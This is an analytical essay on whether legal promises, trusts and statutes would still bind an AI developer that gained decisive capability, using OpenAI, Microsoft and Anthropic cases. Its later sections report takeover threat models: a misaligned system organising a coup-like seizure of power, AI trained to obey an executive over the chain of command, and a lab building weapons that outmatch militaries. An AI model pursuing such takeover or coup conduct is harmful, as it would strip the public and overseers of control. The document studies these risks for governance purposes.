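# Whether contracts and property rights would bind an AI developer with decisive capability

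## What makes a promise binding, and what decisive capability would change

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make promises to investors, governments, customers and the public. Some of these promises are contracts, and investors also own property in the companies as shares. A company that breaks a promise can expect a lawsuit, a fine, a cancelled loan or a staff walkout. Any party able to impose such a loss is an enforcer. Contracts and property rights bind companies in practice largely because enforcers can impose losses too large for companies to ignore.

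Some researchers think a developer whose AI systems far outstripped everyone else's could become too rich or too strong for any court or government to discipline. Something other than the threat of punishment would then have to hold it to its earlier promises. Whether anything could is partly a legal question and partly a question about incentives and engineering, and "binding" means something different in each.

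### Contracts, property and enforcement

A contract is a promise, or a set of promises, that courts will back with a remedy. This is roughly the definition in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) draws on. A remedy is what a court can order after a breach, usually payment of money. If a seller agrees to supply goods for $4 that the buyer expects to resell for $10, and the goods never arrive, the buyer can claim the lost profit of $6, or $10 if they have already paid. Either sum leaves the buyer as well off as delivery would have. A court can also order the seller to do what the contract requires (specific performance), but judges treat this as the exception. A promiser who took every reasonable care still owes the money, unless one of a few narrow excuses applies,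 such as impossibility.

Most contracts also need a bargain, in which each side gives something in return for the other's promise. Courts will not normally enforce a promise to make a gift, though American law makes an exception for pledges to charity.

A property right gives its owner control over a thing and, above all, the right to keep other people out of it. Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights (to use the thing, exclude others, license it and transfer it), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) notes that on a broad view anything transferable counts as property, including company shares. A contract gives a claim against the party that made it, whereas everyone has a duty to respect property. Some property interests also survive a sale. For example, a right of way across a field binds whoever buys the field. Lenders ask for collateral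 because a property right reaches further than a promise to repay. If the borrower defaults, the lender can take the collateral, sell it and keep what it is owed.

Contracts and property both rely on third-party enforcement, in which someone outside the relationship compels the parties to comply. In the encyclopedia's example, workers occupy a steel factory against the owner's wishes. The owner can call the police to remove them at public expense rather than fight them herself. Wallis and North (2013) contrast this with self-enforcing agreements, which people keep because they would otherwise lose a valuable relationship or face retaliation from the other side.

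Outside enforcement has weaknesses even in ordinary times. In *Enforcement*, the economic historian Douglass North (2012) writes that performance is often hard to measure and that enforcers have interests of their own. A government that relies on a developer's systems, for instance, may hesitate to punish it.

### A running example

In this invented example, a developer has promised 20 percent of its annual profits above $100 billion to a public trust, in which trustees manage assets for the public's benefit. In a year with profits of $150 billion, the trust would receive $10 billion. Outside investors own 30 percent of the developer's stock, and founders and staff own the rest.

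Today the trustees could sue the developer for breach of contract. The developer might reply that it got nothing in return for its promise, and the trustees might then have to rely on the exception for charitable pledges. If the trustees won, court officers could seize the developer's assets or take money from its bank accounts. Members of the public probably could not sue, but in most American states the attorney general supervises charitable trusts and could press trustees who failed to act.

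A share gives an investor a vote, a part of any dividend the board declares, and a part of whatever remains if the company winds up, but no promise of a fixed payment. With 30 percent of the votes, the outside investors could not outvote the insiders, so they would depend on the courts, where they could sue directors who enriched insiders at the company's expense. A securities regulator could also step in if the developer had misled them.

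The investors have one legal advantage over the trust. Company directors are fiduciaries, people with a legal duty of loyalty to those whose interests they manage. The developer owes the trust only what it promised, performed in good faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* (2015) explains that a fiduciary's duties can grow as the other side becomes more vulnerable, while a party to a contract can remain self-interested and need not take on new burdens when circumstances change.

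### Three senses of "binding"

The developer's contract with the trust may be legally binding, in which case a court would hold the developer liable for breaking it. But the contract's legal validity does not ensure that the trust is paid.

A promise can also bind because keeping it is in the promiser's interest. The developer pays the $10 billion because refusing would cost it more in damages, lost customers or lost credit. And a promise can bind because breaking it is physically hard. If the developer had already handed over an asset it could not recover, changing its mind later would make little difference.

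Social scientists have long distinguished between keeping a promise out of interest and keeping it because one cannot do otherwise. North's *Institutions and Credible Commitment* takes this distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. A commitment has "motivational" credibility if the parties still want to honour it when the time comes, and "imperative" credibility if they cannot act otherwise, either because someone coerces them or because they have lost the freedom to choose. Shepsle illustrates the loss of choice with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) similarly distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options.

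The distinction between coercion and loss of choice matters for a developer that might become very powerful. Coercion works only while the coercer is the stronger party, whereas a physical restraint such as a rope holds until someone cuts it, whoever is stronger. This section therefore groups court orders with incentives and treats physical difficulty as a separate category.

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept, because when the time comes, keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser test, which requires only that others believe the promiser will follow through. That test is too weak for a trust that needs the money, since people can believe a promise and be wrong. Sincerity is not enough either, because the developer's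 founders might be sincere, and the trustees might know it, but the promise could still fail years later if breaking it had become attractive.

Rulers faced this difficulty long before AI companies did. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes two ways a ruler can commit to a set of rules. The ruler can build a record of responsible behaviour or accept constraints that leave no leeway for breaking the rules. A record is evidence only of conduct under past conditions, and those conditions can change. The economist Roger Myerson (2019) notes that a leader needs supporters to win power but may be able to enjoy it without them, and so may be tempted to ignore their claims afterwards. Because would-be supporters can foresee this, he argues, a leader under constitutional constraints can have an advantage in recruiting them over an unconstrained one. A developer raising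 money from outside investors has a similar reason to want such constraints.

### What decisive capability would change

Decisive capability is an AI advantage large enough that no enforcer, alone or with others, could make its holder comply. It is related to "decisive strategic advantage", a concept the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, under which an actor has this advantage if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about its AI, adopt a version in which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and can keep that position indefinitely.

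A developer could have decisive capability without ruling the world. To stop paying the trust, the developer in the running example would only need to remain beyond the reach of everyone who might make it pay, for as long as the payments fell due. A decisive strategic advantage is the strongest form of this position. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this advantage depends on its holder's situation, because technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Decisive capability likewise depends on how strong the enforcers are and whether they act together.

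Whether decisive capability is even possible is disputed. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage can exist, since its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm rivals with today's systems but still give no decisive edge over rivals only slightly behind. Both works are mainly about competition between states, so it is unclear how far these doubts apply to a firm.

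As of December 2026, no AI firm has decisive capability. Every developer still answers to courts, governments, lenders or suppliers that could make it comply.

A firm could lose its fear of some enforcers long before it lost its fear of all of them. To outgrow an enforcer is to become so much stronger or richer that its penalties no longer matter. A developer might outgrow its bank, say, while remaining entirely at the mercy of the state in which it operates. (Forethought uses the word more narrowly, for an economy that comes to dwarf the rest of the world's.)

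If a developer gained decisive capability, its contract with the trust would remain valid, but its incentives to honor the contract would change. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem: a penalty that deters the promiser today may be too small once the promiser is much stronger. A fixed fine of $1 billion matters a great deal to a company that earns $5 billion a year but very little to one that earns $5 trillion. Damages owed to the trust would instead grow with the company, because a court would measure them by the profits the trust should have shared. But they would be hard to collect, because no officer of the court could compel the company to pay.

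Patell and Guest also raise the type-shift problem, in which the people who control the promiser, or their aims, may change after the promise is made. New executives might replace the founders who made the pledge, or the founders might want different things once great power is within reach. Patell and Guest have governments in mind, but the problem also applies to companies, where a share sale or a boardroom dispute can change who is in charge.

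Two devices address these problems. In escrow, a third party holds an asset that the promiser forfeits by breaking the promise. This changes the promiser's incentives only if the asset is still worth enough to matter and the third party can still hold on to it. A foreclosure guarantee is a step taken now that makes breaking the promise later impossible or very hard. It avoids the question of how large a penalty must be, but a barrier that looks solid today might not stop a developer with much better technology.

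### How an obligation can fail

Commercial law treats open breach, an outright refusal to do what one promised, as a fairly ordinary event. Suppose a seller has agreed to sell an item for $10 to a buyer who values it at $15, and a stranger then offers $16. The seller can sell to the stranger, pay the first buyer $5 in damages and still come out a dollar ahead. Some courts and legal theorists approve, because the item goes to the person who values it most and the first buyer loses nothing. But the first buyer is protected only because the seller can be forced to pay the damages, and a developer with decisive capability could refuse both to keep its promise and to pay for breaking it.

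Lawful escape means ending or weakening an obligation through amendment, renegotiation, reinterpretation or a change in the law. The trustees in the running example might agree, under pressure or in return for a favour, to raise the profit threshold from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In a year with profits of $150 billion, the trust would then receive nothing and have no breach to sue over.

A developer hollows out an obligation when it keeps to the letter but makes the thing promised lose its value. Suppose outside investors hold 300 of the developer's 1,000 shares, and the board issues 2,000 new shares to insiders at a token price. The investors still own 300 shares, but their stake has fallen from 30 percent to 10. Moving profits to a separate company that owes the trust nothing would similarly harm the trust. The duty of good faith forbids a party to a contract from using its discretion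 to take back a benefit it has already promised, and the duty of loyalty limits what directors can do to shareholders. These protections work only if someone notices the manoeuvre, proves it and finds a court able to act.

Firms well short of decisive capability can also lawfully escape a promise or hollow it out. Both require influence over trustees, boards or legislators, which large companies often already have. A promise could therefore become worthless while every enforcer still had the power to uphold it.

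### Who would hold the capability

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that, in the extreme, almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. It matters a great deal for a company's promises whether the company itself holds that power.

The firm as an institution might hold the decisive capability, with its board, managers, staff and shareholders still in their usual roles. The firm that made the promise would then also have the power to break it, and pressure from inside the firm might still have some influence after outsiders could no longer enforce the promise.

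The holder might instead be a few people inside the firm. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that capabilities useful for a coup could become concentrated among just a few AI company executives or government officials. In that case the developer's own board could be as helpless as the trust, and the insiders might never have made any promise in their own names. This is an acute form of the type-shift problem, and it doesn't require the technology to misbehave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that AI can alter power relations among people and institutions without acting independently.

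The remaining possibility is an AI system that none of these people controls. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean military coup of 1973 and suggests that a sufficiently autonomous, misaligned system (one pursuing aims its makers did not intend) might organise something similar through remote coordination. The developer could then be willing to pay the trust but unable to. Contracts and property rights hold people and institutions to their commitments, and an AI system outside anyone's control would have made none. The question of whether contracts and property rights would still bind a developer with decisive capability is therefore mainly about the firm and the few people who might control it.

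## Find out who can enforce the promise and who can change it

A developer needs no special power to amend a promise or drain it of value, so an assessment can start from documents that already exist. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Who is owed the promise? A lender can complain of a breach in its own name. "Humanity" cannot, unless the law appoints someone to act for it.
2. Who may sue, and how long do they have?
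3. What could a court order if they won?
4. Who may amend or waive the promise, and who decides whether a condition in it has come about?
5. What does the enforcer depend on? It may need facts that only the developer holds, money for a long case, or the jobs and taxes that the developer brings.

The trustees in the running example would have to rely on the developer's own accounts to learn whether profits had passed $100 billion. For a real promise, the contracts, charters and regulatory agreements set out who can enforce it and who can change it. Their terms can be weaker than the accompanying announcements.

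### OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise capital. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any money left after all investors had reached their caps would go to the nonprofit.

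In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the new company and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Suppose, for illustration, that the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $200 billion under the cap and $312 billion from a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, it would get $9 trillion under the cap but only $2.6 trillion from the stake, before any extra shares. The nonprofit therefore gains from the exchange if OpenAI does moderately well, but loses most of the money if OpenAI becomes immensely rich, which is the case the cap was meant for.

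The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have fought the exchange in court. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that part of the plan after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying fully with its legal obligations. OpenAI was responding to a petition that had raised the scope of Bonta's authority and the choice between Californian and Delaware law, so his right to act was also in dispute.

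Both officials let the recapitalisation proceed on conditions. Delaware's announcement states without qualification that the nonprofit "will retain control" of the new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. But under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors only while it holds a special class of stock, which its own board may decide to give up. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in the special stock's rights, which gives him time to go to court but no veto.

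Other terms are firmer. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns. The nonprofit board's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the memorandum sets no penalty, so the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy.

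Enforcing the promise falls first to the nonprofit's directors, many of whom may also be directors of the company. The conditions require only two directors who sit solely on the nonprofit's board, and they gave OpenAI a year to meet that requirement. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His evidence concerns the old structure. If the safety committee stopped a profitable release, that would be strong evidence against his claim.

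California depends on OpenAI too. Its attorney general relied solely on information and representations from OpenAI, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The state also has a reason to avoid driving the company away. According to the memorandum, OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits. OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters there.

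Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's original promise. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, the chief executive and president removed, and the for-profit company dismantled, as Ruwitch (2026) reported. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected his claims because it found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune (2026). The cut-off dates for the alleged harm ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, The American Bazaar reported.

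Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise, and the case will leave that question open unless an appeal court revives it. But it does show that when a promise weakens gradually, the time limit for suing can start at the first signs, years before the change that causes widespread alarm.

OpenAI lawfully got out of its profit cap by amendment, while two regulators watched. It first proposed to drop its promise of nonprofit control too, but has kept that promise in form.

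### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft financed much of OpenAI's early growth, and for years it had rights only to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. This limit was supposed to keep the most powerful systems with an organisation devoted to the public rather than a commercial partner, but the public was not a party to the contract.

Under the clause, OpenAI's own board at first decided when the company had reached AGI, so one party to the contract could judge when the other party's rights ended. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) documents, from company announcements and press reports, how the companies then repeatedly changed the test. An undisclosed 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A profit figure is easier to check than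 the charter's definition, but deciding whether a system *could* earn that much still takes judgement.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft until verification, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI could therefore no longer end Microsoft's rights just by declaring AGI, but nothing in the announced terms let the panel act before OpenAI made a declaration.

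On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms that made both irrelevant. Under OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a licence to models and products through 2032. Neither right now depends on anyone deciding whether AGI has arrived. According to the Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), OpenAI may sell its technology more widely, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host the models in return for continued revenue and the removal of the AGI clause.

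The two companies lawfully deleted a limit that neither wanted any longer, and the public, like any other outsider, had no contractual right to object. Microsoft's rights became more secure, at least on paper, because fixed dates replaced a condition that could have ended them just as OpenAI became very powerful. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined such an outcome, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and owes them nothing more. The investors would have no legal recourse because they had signed those terms.

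### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to build an enforcer into its own structure. A trust holds a special Class T share that lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest, but ordinarily only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. The trust is therefore meant to be a stockholder without a financial stake.

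The trust can now elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, so Anthropic has kept its promise to phase in a majority. But Anthropic's share-sale filing expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The right to elect a majority also does not guarantee one in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that in early October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was empty, so its appointees held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

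The public cannot enforce the trust, which is a "purpose trust" with a stated aim and no beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who drafted it, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company may enforce it, as may groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's stock for long enough. The Delaware statute they cite covers trusts for noncharitable purposes, so the state's attorney general probably lacks the supervisory role she has over OpenAI's nonprofit. If the trustees neglected humanity's interests, it would be up to the company they oversee and those stockholders to enforce the trust.

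Morley and his co-authors also describe three routes for amendment. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority. And a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this third route a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* objects that nobody can assess the failsafe without knowing the thresholds and who controls the voting shares. The objection is sound, because a group that already held half the votes would need only another 10 percent to reach a 60 percent threshold, but another 45 percent to reach a 95 percent threshold.

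Under the terms of Anthropic's initial public offering, which closed in November 2026, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The founders therefore control the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who hold another special class of stock, side with them. If that is right, the trust binds the founders only while enough employees support it.

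The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain at the company for 90 days straight, while the trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace its members (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). These terms address the type-shift problem, since power would pass from departing founders to trustees bound to the same mission. But the trustees choose their own successors, for renewable one-year terms, after notifying a board committee (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic's president sits on that committee under an exemption from the stock exchange's usual independence rules, according to KSL.

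Going public also lets more investors enforce the promise. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose, but only if they own enough stock. For a private company the minimum is 2 percent, or about $30 billion of stock at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported. For a listed company $2 million of stock is enough, or about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November. Many investors could bring such a case, but they would probably find it hard to win, because the law protects any informed, disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve.

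Suppliers have more precise rights. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic's stock but have no ordinary votes, while suppliers' contracts specify when the company can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner points out that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. They do show that a company's obligations can be drafted much more precisely when the other side has lawyers and money at stake.

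### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Anthropic made the pledge to no one in particular and received nothing in return, so it was hardly a contract. The board could revise the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A regulator or investor might have sued if the company had misled people about its conduct, but the company could avoid that charge by announcing any change.

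Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would help no one while competitors continued. According to the revised policy, if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports, and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

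Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried in the same article that without fixed tripwires, danger could build gradually and never set off an alarm. The Center for AI Safety cited the decision as one of the reasons for a statement it organised in November 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Anthropic's argument about what makes the world safer may be right, but the pledge failed as a commitment. Its competitors were racing in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic revised the policy through the policy's own procedure, so it escaped the pledge lawfully rather than openly breaching it.

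A company can pause without having pledged to. Mowshowitz took the October share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only alongside the rest of the industry, though it would let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No outsider could have forced Anthropic to delay or stopped it from ending the delay early.

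### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and leading technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. About 20 executives and investors attended, including the heads of Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia (Görgen 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). The accord encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, name a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their systems, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that this committee is each company's own board.

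No public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not name any. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticises the agreement for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

It is hard to see how a company could openly breach this accord. A company that never hired an auditor, for example, would only have ignored a recommendation. Its reputation might suffer, and the president might be displeased, but a president can change their mind or leave office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning a private standards body, due by early 2027, that would decide how companies should report incidents. If its members signed a contract to obey its rules, they could at least sue one another for breaking them.

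### State laws that turn policies into duties

Three state legislatures have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits matter for the fifth question on the checklist because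 they make an enforcer less dependent on the developer's own account.

SB 53 makes a published policy enforceable but lets the developer write most of it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's consent. It could delete a pledge to pause and then continue training. The fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A developer might still comply to avoid a public court case or multiple fines for repeated violations.

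The table compares the promises with these statutory duties. OpenAI's profit cap and its nonprofit's control have separate rows because they fared differently.

| Promise or duty | Who is owed | Who may sue | What a court could order | Who can change it | What the enforcer depends on | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | The nonprofit | The nonprofit; attorneys general | Payment to the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board and investors, subject to state review | OpenAI's figures | Lawful escape (2025) |
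| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | The nonprofit and the public | The nonprofit; attorneys general | Compliance | The nonprofit's board, after 21 days' notice to California | OpenAI's information; in California, also its jobs and taxes | Kept in form |
| AGI clause | OpenAI and Microsoft | Either company | Damages or performance | Both companies together | Proof of AGI | Lawful escape (2026) |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No beneficiaries, only a stated purpose | Anthropic; qualifying stockholders | Compliance with the trust's terms | Trustees with stockholders; a stockholder supermajority alone | Anthropic's information | Kept, with an override |
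| Anthropic's pause pledge | No one in particular | No one, unless Anthropic misled people | No order to pause | Anthropic's board | Publicity | Lawful escape (2026) |
| White House accord | No one in particular | No one | Nothing | Each company, in practice | The president's interest | Too early to tell; no legal duty to breach |
| California SB 53 | The public | Attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Legislature; developers rewrite their own frameworks | Developers' reports; whistleblowers | In force |
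| New York RAISE Act | The public | Attorney general | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation | Legislature | Developers' reports | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public | The state | Statutory penalties | Legislature | Developers' reports; independent audits from 2028 | Starts January 2027 |

### A record made under strong enforcers

None of the five cases is an established open breach. Musk accused OpenAI of one, but his case ended before anyone ruled on it. The lack of an established breach is weak evidence that developers keep their word. As long as courts and regulators can impose heavy losses, a company that wants to escape a promise will usually try to amend it first, whether it is scrupulous or merely afraid of a lawsuit. Both kinds of company would have much the same record so far, and would behave differently only once the fear was gone.

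For the same reason, the record does not show that developers will abandon their promises when they can. OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, and Anthropic gave its trust the board majority it had promised. Microsoft agreed to end the AGI clause and benefited from the change. Five prominent cases involving a handful of companies are also too few to estimate how often developers break their promises.

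There is more evidence about how developers lawfully get out of promises. The profit cap, the AGI clause and the pause pledge all ended while every enforcer still had its full power, and ending them took a board vote or a counterparty's signature. A more powerful developer would get such approval more easily, because trustees and business partners would have more to gain from pleasing it and legislators would have more to fear from its departure. If a developer can cancel a promise by itself today, there is no reason to expect the promise to bind it more tightly once it is more powerful.

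The attorneys general got OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in charge. They had clear legal standing, more than a year to negotiate and their own advisers. They also had leverage, because a challenge from either state could have held up a recapitalisation that OpenAI needed to raise money on ordinary terms. A developer that could pay for its own growth and ignore a court order would have had much less reason to wait for their decision.

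## Judge whether the developer could outgrow its enforcers

There are two main ways a developer could escape the kind of leverage that the attorneys general had over OpenAI. Its AI might become so much better than anyone else's that governments could neither do without it nor protect themselves from it. Or the developer might become richer than everyone who could punish it.

### How a lead of a few months could become a large one

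*Could a company overpower nations?* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) begins with the growing need to use AI to defend against AI. Software developers already rely on it to find and patch security flaws in time. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, and armies against other armies' AI. A government can switch between suppliers as long as several companies sell systems of similar quality.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Cotra worries that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a gap of a few months could separate very different systems. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, a developer with a three-month lead is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival. If research went ten times faster, capability would double every 12 days, and the same lead would amount to seven and a half doublings, making the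 leader about 180 times as capable. Police and armed forces might then be unable to protect themselves from the leader's AI without relying on that same AI.

If the leader then sold its best system, law enforcement and the military would depend on a single supplier. They would be worse off still if the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive over the ordinary chain of command. Cotra thinks that if the company instead kept the system to itself, it might quickly develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

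All this depends on how much AI speeds up research, and the evidence so far is mixed. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Even if Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, and about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

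The leading companies also still seem close together. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had documented only two months earlier, also scored about 21 percent, so the gap amounts to roughly two months of Anthropic's own progress.

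Scores for public models could miss a lead that a company keeps to itself. A joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December gives some evidence about unreleased models. While testing such models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This suggests that neither company was far ahead in this field, but they withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out the gap in months.

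### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought describes a way to gain overwhelming power without attacking anyone. For the past few generations, countries have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years, and two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AI that could do both mental and physical work would change this. A country could turn output into more AI and robot labour, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would keep rising.

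In Davidson's simplest model, output after time *t* is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and *k* is the same constant for everyone. If *k* is 0.01 and two economies start at 2 and 1, by time 40 the larger has reached 10 and the smaller about 1.7, so the larger has grown from twice the other's size to six times. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

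Davidson raises several objections to the model, the first of which concerns trade. Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country with 25 percent of world output could not outgrow the other 75 percent. It would need to start with more than half. No country is self-sufficient, and one that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate, for example, essential steps in making computer chips. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this setback if its economy would soon recover.

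He takes technological diffusion more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, by taking products apart or training their own AI on the leader's outputs. The leader would also want to sell its AI to foreign firms with factories and workers, so much of the new machinery would be abroad. Diffusion might still be too slow for followers to keep up. If the leader improved its products 100 times faster than companies do today, a competitor working at human speed would finish each copy long after the original was obsolete. A competitor with good AI of its own would do better, so this objection also depends on how close the rivals are to the leader.

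A single company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Davidson suggests it might automate its research before anyone else, buy up most of the world's AI chips, and then hold off the government for months or years by lobbying, fighting antitrust cases and making officials rely on its services. Most of these tactics are legal.

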